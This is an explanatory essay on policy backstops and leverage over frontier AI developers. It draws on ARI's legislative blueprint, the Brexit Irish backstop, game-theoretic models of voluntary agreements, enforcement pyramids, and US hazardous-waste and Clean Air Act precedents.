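# Policy backstops and leverage over frontier AI development

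## What is a policy backstop, and what is leverage over an AI developer?

A policy backstop is a rule or power fixed in advance that takes effect if a preferred arrangement fails. Under the preferred arrangement, the parties might keep a voluntary commitment, agree on a code or meet a standard. Governments use backstops when they would rather not impose rules straight away but want a fallback in case cooperation fails.

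Frontier AI in the United States is one such case. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had still not released the text in September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact at the end of September after meeting executives from the leading companies. While the framework stays unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what happens, if anything, to a company that stops cooperating, whereas a backstop would set the consequences in advance.

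A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers who need a more precise definition often use computing power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover a company that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies qualify. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability, since better algorithms let later models match earlier ones with less of it, and wants the regulator to revisit the threshold on a fixed cycle.

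A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given capabilities. ARI counts three US states that have passed laws about these frameworks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president renamed AI "Super Intelligence", but proposals written before the change call it CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information.

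Preemption is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It matters for backstops because state law binds American developers while Congress fails to agree on a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators were working in September on a text that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. ARI instead proposes federal rules that set a minimum, with states free to pass stricter laws.

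### The four parts

A backstop has a preferred arrangement, a trigger, a consequence, and a way to lift the consequence. The trigger is the date, event, measurement or finding that brings the backstop into effect. People tend to argue about the consequence and neglect how it would be lifted, which can be a mistake, as the best-known recent backstop outside AI shows.

The United Kingdom's plan to leave the EU's single market and customs union would have made the land border between Northern Ireland and Ireland an ordinary external EU border, with customs and product checks. Neither side wanted that, because an open border was closely linked to the 1998 Good Friday Agreement. The British government hoped to deal with the problem in later talks on future trade, but the EU, pressed by Ireland, wanted a binding commitment before those talks began. The Institute for Government's *Irish backstop*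 describes how the two sides then reached the withdrawal agreement of November 2018, whose protocol on Northern Ireland contained the backstop.

The preferred arrangement was a later agreement that would keep the border open by other means. Both sides promised to use their "best endeavours" to conclude it before the transition period ended, then due in December 2020. The trigger was the end of that period without such an agreement, and no finding or vote was required. The *Technical Explanatory Note* (2018) from DExEU, the British ministry for leaving the EU, records that both parties intended the backstop provisions for that scenario only.

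The result was a single customs territory covering the EU and the whole UK. A House of Lords committee set out the terms in the UK Parliament's *Brexit*. Britain would have had to align its tariffs on goods from the rest of the world with the EU's. It could not have let environmental or labour standards fall below the EU level at the end of the transition, and it would have had to match EU rules on state aid as those rules changed. Northern Ireland would also have had to follow a list of EU product rules that filled 68 pages of an annex. The negotiators wrote the fallback out in full years before anyone could know whether it would apply.

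The backstop would have been hard to lift. It was to last "unless and until" a later agreement replaced it. Either side could give notice that it thought the protocol should end, and a joint committee would then meet at ministerial level within six months, but both sides had to consent to ending it. If one side refused, the other could go to arbitration. The attorney general, Geoffrey Cox, told the House of Commons that neither party had a unilateral right to terminate the protocol and that it would continue in international law even if negotiations had broken down.

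Parliament repeatedly rejected the deal, and the backstop never took effect. The missing exit was one of several objections. Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party objected to different rules on the two sides of the Irish Sea, and other supporters of Brexit objected to losing control of tariffs. The October 2019 replacement "abolishes the backstop entirely", according to the UK Government's *Explainer for the New Ireland/Northern Ireland Protocol*, and substitutes a standing arrangement under which Northern Ireland follows EU rules on goods and customs. The Institute for Government notes that this looked much like the EU's proposal of February 2018, which Theresa May, then prime minister, had said no British prime minister could ever agree to. The main addition was a consent mechanism that provided a way out. This exit made it easier for London to accept a consequence it had once refused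 outright, though it was not the only reason, since Great Britain also regained the control over trade policy that it would have lost under the 2018 deal.

### Four kinds of backstop

The Northern Ireland backstop was an automatic default rule, meaning a rule that applies when nobody agrees, acts or decides otherwise. Ordinary regulation binds everyone from the day it comes into force, whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a default rule has no effect until it is triggered and may never apply. The parties can also read it years ahead and plan around it, which they can't do with a measure that ministers draft in the middle of a crisis. But a default rule is rigid, because it takes effect on its date even if the parties are a week from a deal or the facts have changed since it was drafted.

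A reserve power is a backstop that an official may choose to use. ARI's blueprint includes a fairly complete example. In normal times, developers would follow safety frameworks that meet federal standards. If those standards were not enough to address a danger, a senior official in an office named by statute could order a developer to halt development, internal use or release of a model, to adopt particular safeguards, or to recall a model already in service. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

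Ordinary enforcement punishes the breach of a rule, whereas this power is for conduct that rule-makers did not foresee. Such cases also tempt governments to improvise, and ARI thinks this is already happening. In its blueprint, it accuses the Trump administration of "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer blocked this way does not know what would satisfy the official, how long the block will last or whom to appeal to. The statutory power would answer those questions, though not completely. An official could stop a launch for up to three days without going to court, and for longer while a court considered the government's request for an extension.

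A reserve power also needs people who can use it. ARI expects that private verification firms may one day do much of the checking of whether developers follow their frameworks, with the government as the "backstop" behind them. Even then, ARI would have federal examiners do some of the examinations in every area of risk, so that they keep up with the technology and can reproduce the private firms' work. This requirement seems right to me in general, but it is awkward for a government whose testing centre has no permanent leader.

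Liability and financial backstops determine in advance who pays if prevention fails. A liability rule lets the injured party recover damages from the developer, an insurance requirement ensures that money is available to pay them, and a public fund can cover losses beyond what any insurer will accept. Unlike regulation, which prescribes a company's conduct, liability lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay if they prove inadequate. A bailout, by contrast, is improvised after the loss, when the government has the least bargaining power. Some proposals add a safe harbour, which protects developers from liability if they meet a stated standard.

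Companies also set such rules for themselves. A safety framework works as a backstop if it commits the developer to stop training or withhold a model when a test shows a given capability and the safeguards are not ready. The advantage of committing early is that the developer doesn't yet have a finished product and a launch date to defend. But unlike a regulation, the developer's own rule can be changed by the developer at will. ARI criticizes this, and would require every framework to include conditions for stopping, with federal examiners checking compliance.

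### The "federal backstop" of November 2025

In finance a backstop is a guarantee of someone else's debt, and this meaning briefly dominated the AI debate in late 2025. On November 5 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips and data centres and let companies borrow more against the same equity. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly." That night she withdrew the remark, writing that the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in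 the United States (Bajwa, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*, 2025). On October 27 OpenAI had asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including grid equipment for data centres. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted that his denial did not appear to rule out federal guarantees for the industry as a whole. A loan guarantee makes expansion cheaper for the developer by protecting its lenders, which is nearly the opposite of a safety backstop, which raises the penalty for breaking a commitment.

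### Leverage, and who has it

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by changing what it faces if it refuses. Persuasion works differently: a researcher who convinces a developer that a model is dangerous has changed its beliefs and left its alternatives alone. A backstop is one source of leverage, for reasons that bargaining theory explains, but plenty of leverage exists without any rule behind it. Several groups could have some over the few frontier developers:

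- Governments can legislate, buy or refuse to buy, subsidise, and control exports. A developer's home government has the most power. Others have some if they govern a large market, as the EU does, or host a supplier that the industry needs, as the Netherlands does with the chip-equipment maker ASML.
- Chip and cloud suppliers can delay, reprice or refuse the computing power that every developer depends on.
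- Rivals can make a safety commitment cheap by matching it, or costly by releasing a comparable model without it.
- Staff can refuse work, leave for a competitor, or take what they know to a regulator. Under ARI's blueprint a whistleblower's report could prompt a government examination.
- Investors can attach conditions to their money. SoftBank did so with OpenAI, making part of an investment depend on a change in the company's structure.
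- Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it where safeguards are poor.
- Courts can award damages, forbid conduct and force internal documents into the open, but only once somebody sues.

The strength of this leverage depends on how badly the developer needs what the other party controls. OpenAI, for example, had spending commitments that Warren put at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, against annualised revenue of $20 billion in 2025. The commitments included $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia, which had promised to invest up to $100 billion in return. A company with obligations on that scale needs its suppliers and investors to remain willing to do business with it.

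In July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion in chip financing (Constantin, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, 2026). By late August, it was reportedly cutting its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, 2026). One supplier's willingness to take financial risk could therefore affect how much a frontier developer builds, and how soon, with no regulator involved.

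However, suppliers can also depend on their customers. A supplier that has guaranteed a customer's debts loses heavily if the customer fails, so its threat to walk away becomes less believable with every deal. Matt Calkins, the chief executive of the software company Appian, suggested to Quartz that OpenAI was making deals with many partners so that they would not want it to fail. Having leverage also doesn't determine how a company will use it. Nvidia sells more chips when OpenAI builds more data centres, so it has little commercial reason to use its influence to encourage caution.

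## How can a rule that never takes effect change what developers do?

A developer compares what it would lose by cooperating now with what it expects to lose by refusing. A backstop increases the expected loss from refusing. If the increase is large enough, the developer cooperates and the backstop never applies. Economists worked out much of this theory for polluters. For example, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter negotiating under the threat of legislation.

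### The compliance condition

Suppose a government asks a developer to adopt a safeguard that costs c. If the developer refuses, a default rule applies with probability p and costs the developer D. A developer that cares only about its expected costs adopts the safeguard when

pD > c

Suppose the safeguard costs the developer c = 40 and the default would cost it D = 200 (all the numbers in this section are illustrative). Adopting the safeguard is then cheaper than refusing if the probability p that the default is applied exceeds 0.2. At p = 0.5, refusal has an expected cost of 100, so the developer pays 40 for the safeguard and the default stays unused. Anyone who judged the rule by how often the government applied it would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

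This simple version assumes that cooperation removes the risk of the default. In *Legislative Threats* (2006), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck points out that a threat of legislation also contains an "inverse promise" to hold back if the firm does what the legislators ask. If the developer doubts the promise, the threat weakens. Suppose it expects the default with probability 0.5 if it refuses and 0.4 if it cooperates. Cooperation then saves it only 0.1 × 200 = 20, less than the 40 it costs.

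Delay also weakens the threat, even when everyone is sure the default will eventually apply. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, studied farmers whose runoff pollutes a lake or river. The regulator can measure the pollution in the water but not how much comes from each farm. It gives the farmers one period to meet a standard however they like, and imposes a permanent tax on that pollution if they fail. Segerson and Wu prove that this threat can lead the farmers to meet the standard in the cheapest way without anyone ever paying the tax.

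The tax starts a period late, however, so a farmer who ignores the standard avoids one period of compliance costs. If the tax regime then cost him no more than voluntary compliance would have, he would gain by waiting. In Segerson and Wu's model, the regulator can prevent this by taxing pollution above a cutoff set below the standard, so that a farmer under the tax owes something even when the water is clean enough to meet the standard. For a single farmer, their formula implies that this extra charge must at least equal the interest on the compliance cost he saved by waiting. With a compliance cost of 40 a year and interest at 10%, the charge must be at least 4 a year. A default that only imposes the original safeguards later therefore gives developers no reason to adopt them sooner.

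A developer may discount the future much more heavily than a farmer does. If it believes that the first to build some decisive capability will gain a lasting advantage, it may expect the race to be over before the default applies. By then a winner might be rich enough to absorb the cost, and a loser might have little business left to protect. Let q be the probability that the default still matters to the developer when it arrives. The condition becomes pqD > c. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, the expected cost of refusing falls to 30, so the developer no longer pays 40 to avoid it. To restore the threat, the government would have to raise D above 267 or act sooner.

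The threat must also continue after the developer has complied. Segerson and Wu note that if the regulator drops the threat after one good period, farmers who can reverse their measures will stop taking them in the next period. A developer could similarly shrink a testing team or loosen a filter once a backstop expires.

### Bargaining over the terms

In the compliance condition the safeguard is fixed, but governments and developers often negotiate over what it will be. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such bargaining problems in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. When the parties can freely divide a fixed total, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains.

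Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total. Without one, the developer releases its model on its own terms and gets 80, while the public gets 0. The agreement therefore adds 20, and if the two sides split that evenly, the developer ends with 90 and the public with 10. The table shows how this division changes when the default is worth 60 to the developer.

| | No deal: developer | No deal: public | Surplus | Deal: developer | Deal: public |
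|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 80 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Default cuts the developer's payoff to 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Same default, but enforcing it costs the public 40 | 20 | −40 | 120 | 80 | 20 |

The public gains 30 from a default that nobody applies, but only 10 if it would lose heavily from enforcement. If the public would lose 60, as much as the developer, the division would return to 90 and 10. So a default that would hurt the developer gives the government little leverage if it would hurt the public nearly as much.

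*Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, a game-theoretic paper on emission deals, also uses Nash's solution. When the parties can choose any emission level in a continuous range, the deal always leaves emissions above the efficient level. The state does better when it is patient and its bargaining costs are low, and a regulator that starts negotiating three weeks before a model's launch has neither advantage.

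### Penalty defaults

When a contract leaves a gap, courts often fill it with the term that most parties would have wanted. In a 1989 article, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party would *not* want, so that this party has a reason to raise the issue before signing. They called this a penalty default. In American sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one but generally won't supply a missing quantity, so buyers and sellers take care to state the quantity.

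A penalty default can also lead people to disclose private information. *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case about a carrier that delivered a mill's broken shaft late, established that a carrier does not owe compensation for unusual losses it had no reason to foresee. A customer who would lose a great deal from a delay therefore has to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

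Developers usually know more than regulators about what their models can do and what a safeguard would cost. Suppose the default is a strict set of safeguards, which the regulator relaxes for any developer that shows milder ones are enough. A developer with good evidence would want to produce it, while one with bad evidence would keep quiet and accept the default, so the default has to be acceptable to the public. A rule that is merely annoying, such as a long form, might get developers to share their evidence but would leave the public exposed to any developer that stayed silent.

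### The enforcement pyramid

A heavier default gives more leverage only if the government remains likely enough to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) explain why in *Responsive Regulation*, using the example of a regulator whose only effective power is to put a television station off the air. The public would find that unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the station knows it. In the compliance condition, this means that raising D can lower p. If the government replaces a default costing 200 with one costing 1,000, but the chance of using it drops from 0.5 to 0.03, the expected cost falls from 100 to 30.

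Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. Because a firm can see that each refusal leads to the next step, most cases should end near the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite also draw on a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which a rational firm holds out because negotiation postpones its costs and may win concessions. The pyramid can cancel that gain through rising penalties and more frequent inspections.

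They add a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom. The next level is "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the government ratifies them and punishes breaches if the firms don't. This is close to what ARI's blueprint would do with safety frameworks. The next two levels are ordinary regulation, first with discretion over punishment and then without it.

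Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence for this was suggestive at best. Earlier research had grouped 96 Australian regulatory agencies by how they enforced the law, and one group had enormous powers that it almost never used. The central bank could take over other banks, for instance, and oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite call such agencies "benign big guns", but admit that the data can't show how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may never use its powers because companies fear them and comply, or because the industry has too much influence over it.

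A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of social action. Its main evidence is that nonviolent resistance to regimes succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and is less effective when a violent wing operates alongside it. That is a good reason to keep violence out of the pyramid, but it has little bearing on fines or licences. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) raises the more practical worry that gradual escalation has proved difficult for regulators in many respects.

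Escalation also takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a version of tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates first, punishes cheating and forgives firms that return to cooperation. They accept that starting with persuasion fails against a determined profit-maximiser that the regulator will deal with only once. A developer about to release a model that it expects to decide the race is close to this case, because it has little reason to care what the regulator does next. A frontier AI regulator would therefore need a way to skip steps in an emergency, such as the 72-hour order in ARI's blueprint.

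### Threats of law

A legislature can put pressure on an industry before it passes a law. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for an industry governing itself while the state stands ready to step in. Héritier and Eckert (2008) used the idea in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* to study when European industries regulate themselves on environmental matters, and treated a credible threat as a main necessary condition. Halfteck lists three things that can make a legislative threat credible, which are a commitment made in advance, a reputation for following through, and emotion, since an angry legislator may carry out a threat they would otherwise drop.

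But credibility is not always enough. Meyer describes a European Commission threat to the intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and ship. People in the industry thought the threat very credible, but it was still counterproductive.

Firms may also improve their conduct before anyone threatens them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that organising and fighting for a law is costly for consumers. A firm can prevent the fight by improving its conduct until the law is no longer worth that cost. Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 20. If the firm voluntarily provides improvements worth 11, the law would add only 19, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so the campaign doesn't start. The public ends up slightly ahead, with 11 instead of a net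 10. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

In that account, the firm stops improving when the campaign stops being worthwhile, and that point may be well short of what safety requires. The problem is worse with AI because people are unlikely to campaign against a danger they haven't noticed. A developer may make visible improvements, such as better parental controls, while neglecting a risk that only its own researchers understand.

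A firm can also lobby to make the law less likely to pass. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance that a stricter policy passes depends on a lobbying contest between green groups and polluters. In that model, a voluntary agreement that improves welfare always emerges. But lobbying can cost a firm less than complying. If p is 0.4 for the earlier developer with c = 40 and D = 200, refusing costs it 80 on average, so it should comply. If it can spend 15 on lobbying to reduce p to 0.1, its total expected cost falls to 35, so it lobbies instead.

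Halfteck objects to legislative threats on democratic grounds. A legislator who gets results by threatening firms needs no majority, avoids the president's veto, and leaves the courts no statute to review. He concludes that legislators should not use such threats, even though they may work well in the short term. He proposes instead that the legislature pass a law now, postpone its implementation, make it depend on outcomes, and give it an expiry date.

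A law passed in advance that takes effect only if a trigger occurs is effectively a backstop, and it has a practical advantage as well as a democratic one. Because a majority has already passed it, the developer only has to guess whether the trigger will occur and whether someone will repeal or postpone the law first. Lobbyists can still try for repeal, but that is usually harder than blocking a bill.

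### Threats a government would rather not carry out

A threat is time-inconsistent if the party that makes it would prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. The threat in the last row of the bargaining table has this problem. Once talks have failed, enforcing the default leaves the public at −40, while doing nothing leaves it at 0, so an official with a free choice would do nothing. A developer that foresees this still expects 80 if talks fail, and the bargain goes back to 90 for the developer and 10 for the public. The public gets 20 only if the default will apply regardless of what the official then prefers. Segerson and Wu set this problem aside by assuming that imposing the tax costs the regulator little compared with the benefit.

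The most direct way to make the threat credible is to have the default rule take effect automatically. Ayres and Braithwaite compare mandatory punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. But automatic rules are rigid, and a legislature can usually still vote to delay them.

When officials can choose whether to enforce a rule, a reputation for enforcing it can make their threats more credible. A regulator that will deal with the same companies for years may therefore gain from an enforcement action that isn't worthwhile in the case at hand. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest escalating publicly against one persistent offender, after ample warning, so that others learn from it. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator may have few chances to build this reputation before a case with enormous stakes.

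A third approach makes punishment cheaper for the government. Ayres and Braithwaite describe penalties that are painful for a short period, then become milder if the firm helps carry them out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to investigate them and publish the results. An AI regulator might lift a suspension early for a developer that paid for an outside investigation and published the findings.

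Regulators can also bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors, who could count on only tiny fines and so stressed the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite think that even large companies with excellent lawyers find it costly to work out which sanctions a regulator can really use. This may be true of a new regulator, but a bluff is an unreliable backstop, since other developers can learn that the threat is empty once one of them tests it.

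### Free riding

Some threats apply to a whole industry, with a law that will bind every company if together they miss a target. Each company then bears the full cost of its own safeguards but shares the benefit with its rivals. If one developer's cooperation lowers the probability of the law by only 0.1, the developer spends 40 to save an expected 20, so it has reason to leave the effort to others.

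This doesn't always undermine the arrangement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, by Dawson and Segerson, finds that when an industry faces a possible emissions tax, some firms still have an incentive to meet the target. The industry as a whole prefers this to the tax, though it doesn't cut pollution in the cheapest way. Negotiated agreements may be easier to undermine. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) derives a "toughest firm principle," under which the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. Among a few frontier developers, one holdout could set the terms for everybody.

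Segerson and Wu's remedy is a retroactive tax. If the tax covers only future pollution, farmers may collectively miss the target, or some may rely on the efforts of others. If it also covers the period in which they missed the target, the regulator can design it so that the only equilibrium is for the farmers to meet the target voluntarily at the lowest total cost. Retroactivity would also help with the race, because a developer could no longer escape the charge by finishing before the rule took effect. But a retroactive charge can't reverse a catastrophe or be collected from a bankrupt company.

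A simpler option for AI is to apply the default only to the company that refuses. This is possible because a regulator can examine each developer's models separately, whereas runoff from different farms mixes in the water. It also avoids a problem with industry-wide threats. A developer with good safeguards may welcome a law that forces its rivals to match them. For that company D is small or even negative, so the threat gives it no reason to help prevent the law.

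### Cosmetic compliance

A developer might try to satisfy the government without changing much. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, describe agreements under which some firms achieved substantial results while others offered only "symbolic cooperation". Most of the agreements had no explicit penalty for firms that cooperated only symbolically, and some had no way to identify them.

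The compliance condition depends heavily on detection. Suppose real safeguards cost 40, a convincing imitation costs 5, and the government discovers an imitation with probability d. If discovery leads to the default with probability 0.5, the imitation has an expected cost of 5 + 100d. The developer chooses real safeguards only if d is above 0.35. A government that rarely inspects the company would need a much harsher default to compensate, which brings back the problem of the television station.

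One remedy is to tie the trigger to results, as Segerson and Wu's regulator does by testing the water and ignoring what farmers say about their methods. AI has no measurement this simple, since a model can pass a test and still behave dangerously in use, so inspectors also need information from inside the company. Ayres and Braithwaite report that coal mine safety directors privately urged inspectors to insist on repairs that head office had refused to fund. Inspectors heard more of this when they were friendly and persuasive than when they were tough enforcers. The threat of punishment still mattered, because some people talked partly to protect themselves.

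Cosmetic schemes may also suit the government. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) argues that programmes offering firms publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a tax. Firms can join such a programme without believing that the government would otherwise impose something worse.

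### When the government needs the company

A government may depend on the firms it threatens. If developers' spending supports economic growth, or if government departments run on their models, then stopping a developer also hurts the public. Judging by OpenAI's spending commitments, a long suspension could affect many other businesses. This dependence can grow while the backstop sits unused. The public's loss from enforcing the default might rise from 10 when the legislature wrote it to 60 by the time it is triggered, which in the bargaining example would leave the public with no leverage.

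A threat is more credible when the penalty is narrow. Delaying one release does less harm to everyone than closing a company, and officials are more likely to do it. A government can also keep a second supplier, so that a department can switch to another developer's model and loses less when the regulator suspends the first. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that large private buyers sometimes subsidise a competitor to avoid depending on one source. In AI, however, such a subsidy funds another competitor in the race.

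Dependence can also make the officials who negotiate more lenient. Hansen (1997) shows that voluntary agreements with polluters can raise compliance costs and leave society worse off, and that giving the legislature an effective veto makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ayres and Braithwaite propose having outsiders, such as trade unions and citizens' groups, monitor both the firm and the regulator. This would be harder at an AI developer than in a coal mine, because much of what outsiders would need to see is secret for commercial or security reasons.

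## Have backstops worked in other fields?

A backstop can work without ever taking effect, so its successes are hard to count. Four American laws still offer useful evidence because their deadlines and thresholds were reached often enough for others to record what followed.

### Hazardous waste and the "hammer"

In 1976 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to have rules for hazardous waste in place by April 1978. EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order. Congress responded in November 1984 with amendments that set 76 deadlines. Eight of these carried a "hammer", according to *Hazardous Waste* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A hammer was a control written into the statute that would apply automatically if EPA missed the deadline.

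The main hammers applied to land disposal, which includes landfills, storage ponds and injection wells. Congress wanted companies to treat waste before disposing of it this way, and EPA had to set the treatment standards. Under a hard hammer, if EPA missed the deadline for setting a waste's standard, nobody could dispose of that waste on land until EPA set one. The only exemption was for sites whose operators could show that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste stayed dangerous.

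EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) explains how the soft hammer worked. A company could still use a landfill or pond if the site had a double liner, a leak collection system and groundwater monitoring, and if the company certified that it had no practical way to treat the waste. Other forms of land disposal were still allowed. On May 8, 1990, the hard hammer would replace the soft one for any waste that still lacked a standard.

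| Wastes | Deadline | Hammer | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | Hard | Issued the rule a day early |
| "California list" (including liquids with cyanide, metals, PCBs or strong acid) | July 8, 1987 | Hard | Issued the rule that day, but without standards for cyanide and metals, so the ban applied to them |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | Soft | Set standards for some and left the rest to the soft hammer |
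| Second third | June 8, 1989 | Soft | Issued a rule in June 1989 |
| Final third | May 8, 1990 | Hard | Issued the rule that day |

EPA issued all three rules backed by a hard hammer on the deadline or the day before. It left more undone where the default was soft. Its August 1988 rule set no standards for any of the discarded commercial chemicals on the schedule. By July 1989, the hard hammer had taken effect only for certain California list wastes, according to EPA's *Overview of RCRA Land Disposal Restrictions (LDRs)* (1989).

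In April 1988, GAO found that EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due, and on the fourth it had decided 147 of 150 petitions. EPA had met only 24 of the 62 deadlines without hammers, or 39%. Four cases are too few to prove much, and Congress presumably attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most, which EPA might have done first anyway.

Wastes that EPA listed after 1984 make a better comparison. The agency had six months from listing to set the same kind of standard for them, but Congress had provided no automatic ban if the agency was late. EPA missed those deadlines until the Environmental Defense Fund sued. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* describes how that case and another led to four more rules between 1991 and 1998. The six-month deadline was much tighter than the one for older wastes, which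 explains some of the delay but hardly all of it.

The deadlines also delayed other work. EPA estimated that about 2,500 waste facilities might be leaking, but there was no deadline for cleaning them up, and GAO warned that the cleanup could last until 2025. The former head of EPA's solid waste office told the auditors that tasks with deadlines had delayed tasks without them. Hammers were only part of the cause, since most of the 76 deadlines had none. GAO thought Congress would do better to have EPA set measurable goals and report on them.

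Meeting the deadlines didn't stop untreated disposal at once. Where there were too few treatment plants, EPA could give companies up to two more years. EPA (1990) expected the full programme to cover seven million tons of waste disposed of on the surface and 34 million tons in deep wells, but it would not take effect until May 1992.

Without a hammer, a company that dislikes regulation gains from every delay. A hammer gives the company a reason to help the agency finish, because delay then brings a ban. Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that the same logic now applies to lawsuits, since striking down a rule restores the statute's strict default instead of leaving the industry unregulated.

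Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict lending standards that would take effect if a new consumer bureau issued no rules within 18 months. Lenders supplied data, won looser fee limits for small loans and did not sue. They later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules. For debit-card fees, Congress required only that they be "reasonable and proportional" to cost and left the Federal Reserve to set the limit. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the transaction. A court in North Dakota struck down that rule in 2025, and the case is on appeal.

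The contrast is suggestive, but the debit-card lawsuits came from merchants who wanted a lower cap, not from banks trying to escape one. A strict default might have removed the merchants' reason to sue, but it might also have led them to challenge any rule that relaxed it.

### State air plans and highway money

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes its own plan for meeting national limits on six pollutants. If a state's plan is missing or inadequate, EPA must write a federal implementation plan for that state within two years. The deadline was six months under an earlier version of the law, according to *Urban Air Quality Litigation Under the Clean Air Act* (2011).

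EPA has rarely issued federal plans, and it has often done so only after a lawsuit. In 1987, after environmental groups sued, it disapproved the visibility plans of 29 states and issued federal ones. In 1994 it wrote a plan for six counties in California, but only after a court order. Many regulated industries thought the measures draconian. The plan took effect on February 14, 1995, and Congress rescinded it 55 days later, according to McCarthy's (1997) Congressional Research Service report, *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*.

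Sanctions have a better record. If a state has not fixed its plan 18 months after EPA formally finds it deficient, new or modified plants that need a permit must usually offset their emissions with cuts twice as large elsewhere. At 24 months the state also loses access to certain federal highway funds. McCarthy counted 855 formal findings between 1990 and October 1997. EPA imposed sanctions in only 14 cases, and withheld highway money in two, both covering small areas. States generally submitted acceptable plans in time.

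The penalty could start without any official at work. Six of those 14 cases began during a government shutdown that closed EPA, and they ended when EPA reopened.

The highway penalty is milder than it sounds, because safety and public transport projects can be exempt and a state that fixes its plan within four years generally gets the money back. But governors and legislatures care about roads, and McCarthy notes that state officials may cite the threat to press their own legislature to act. As with the coal mine safety directors, an outside threat can strengthen the position of people inside an organisation who already want to comply.

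The sanctions are good at getting states to produce plans, but the figures show much less effect on air quality. The sanctions apply when a state fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, so a state with an approved plan can miss the air-quality standard without triggering them.

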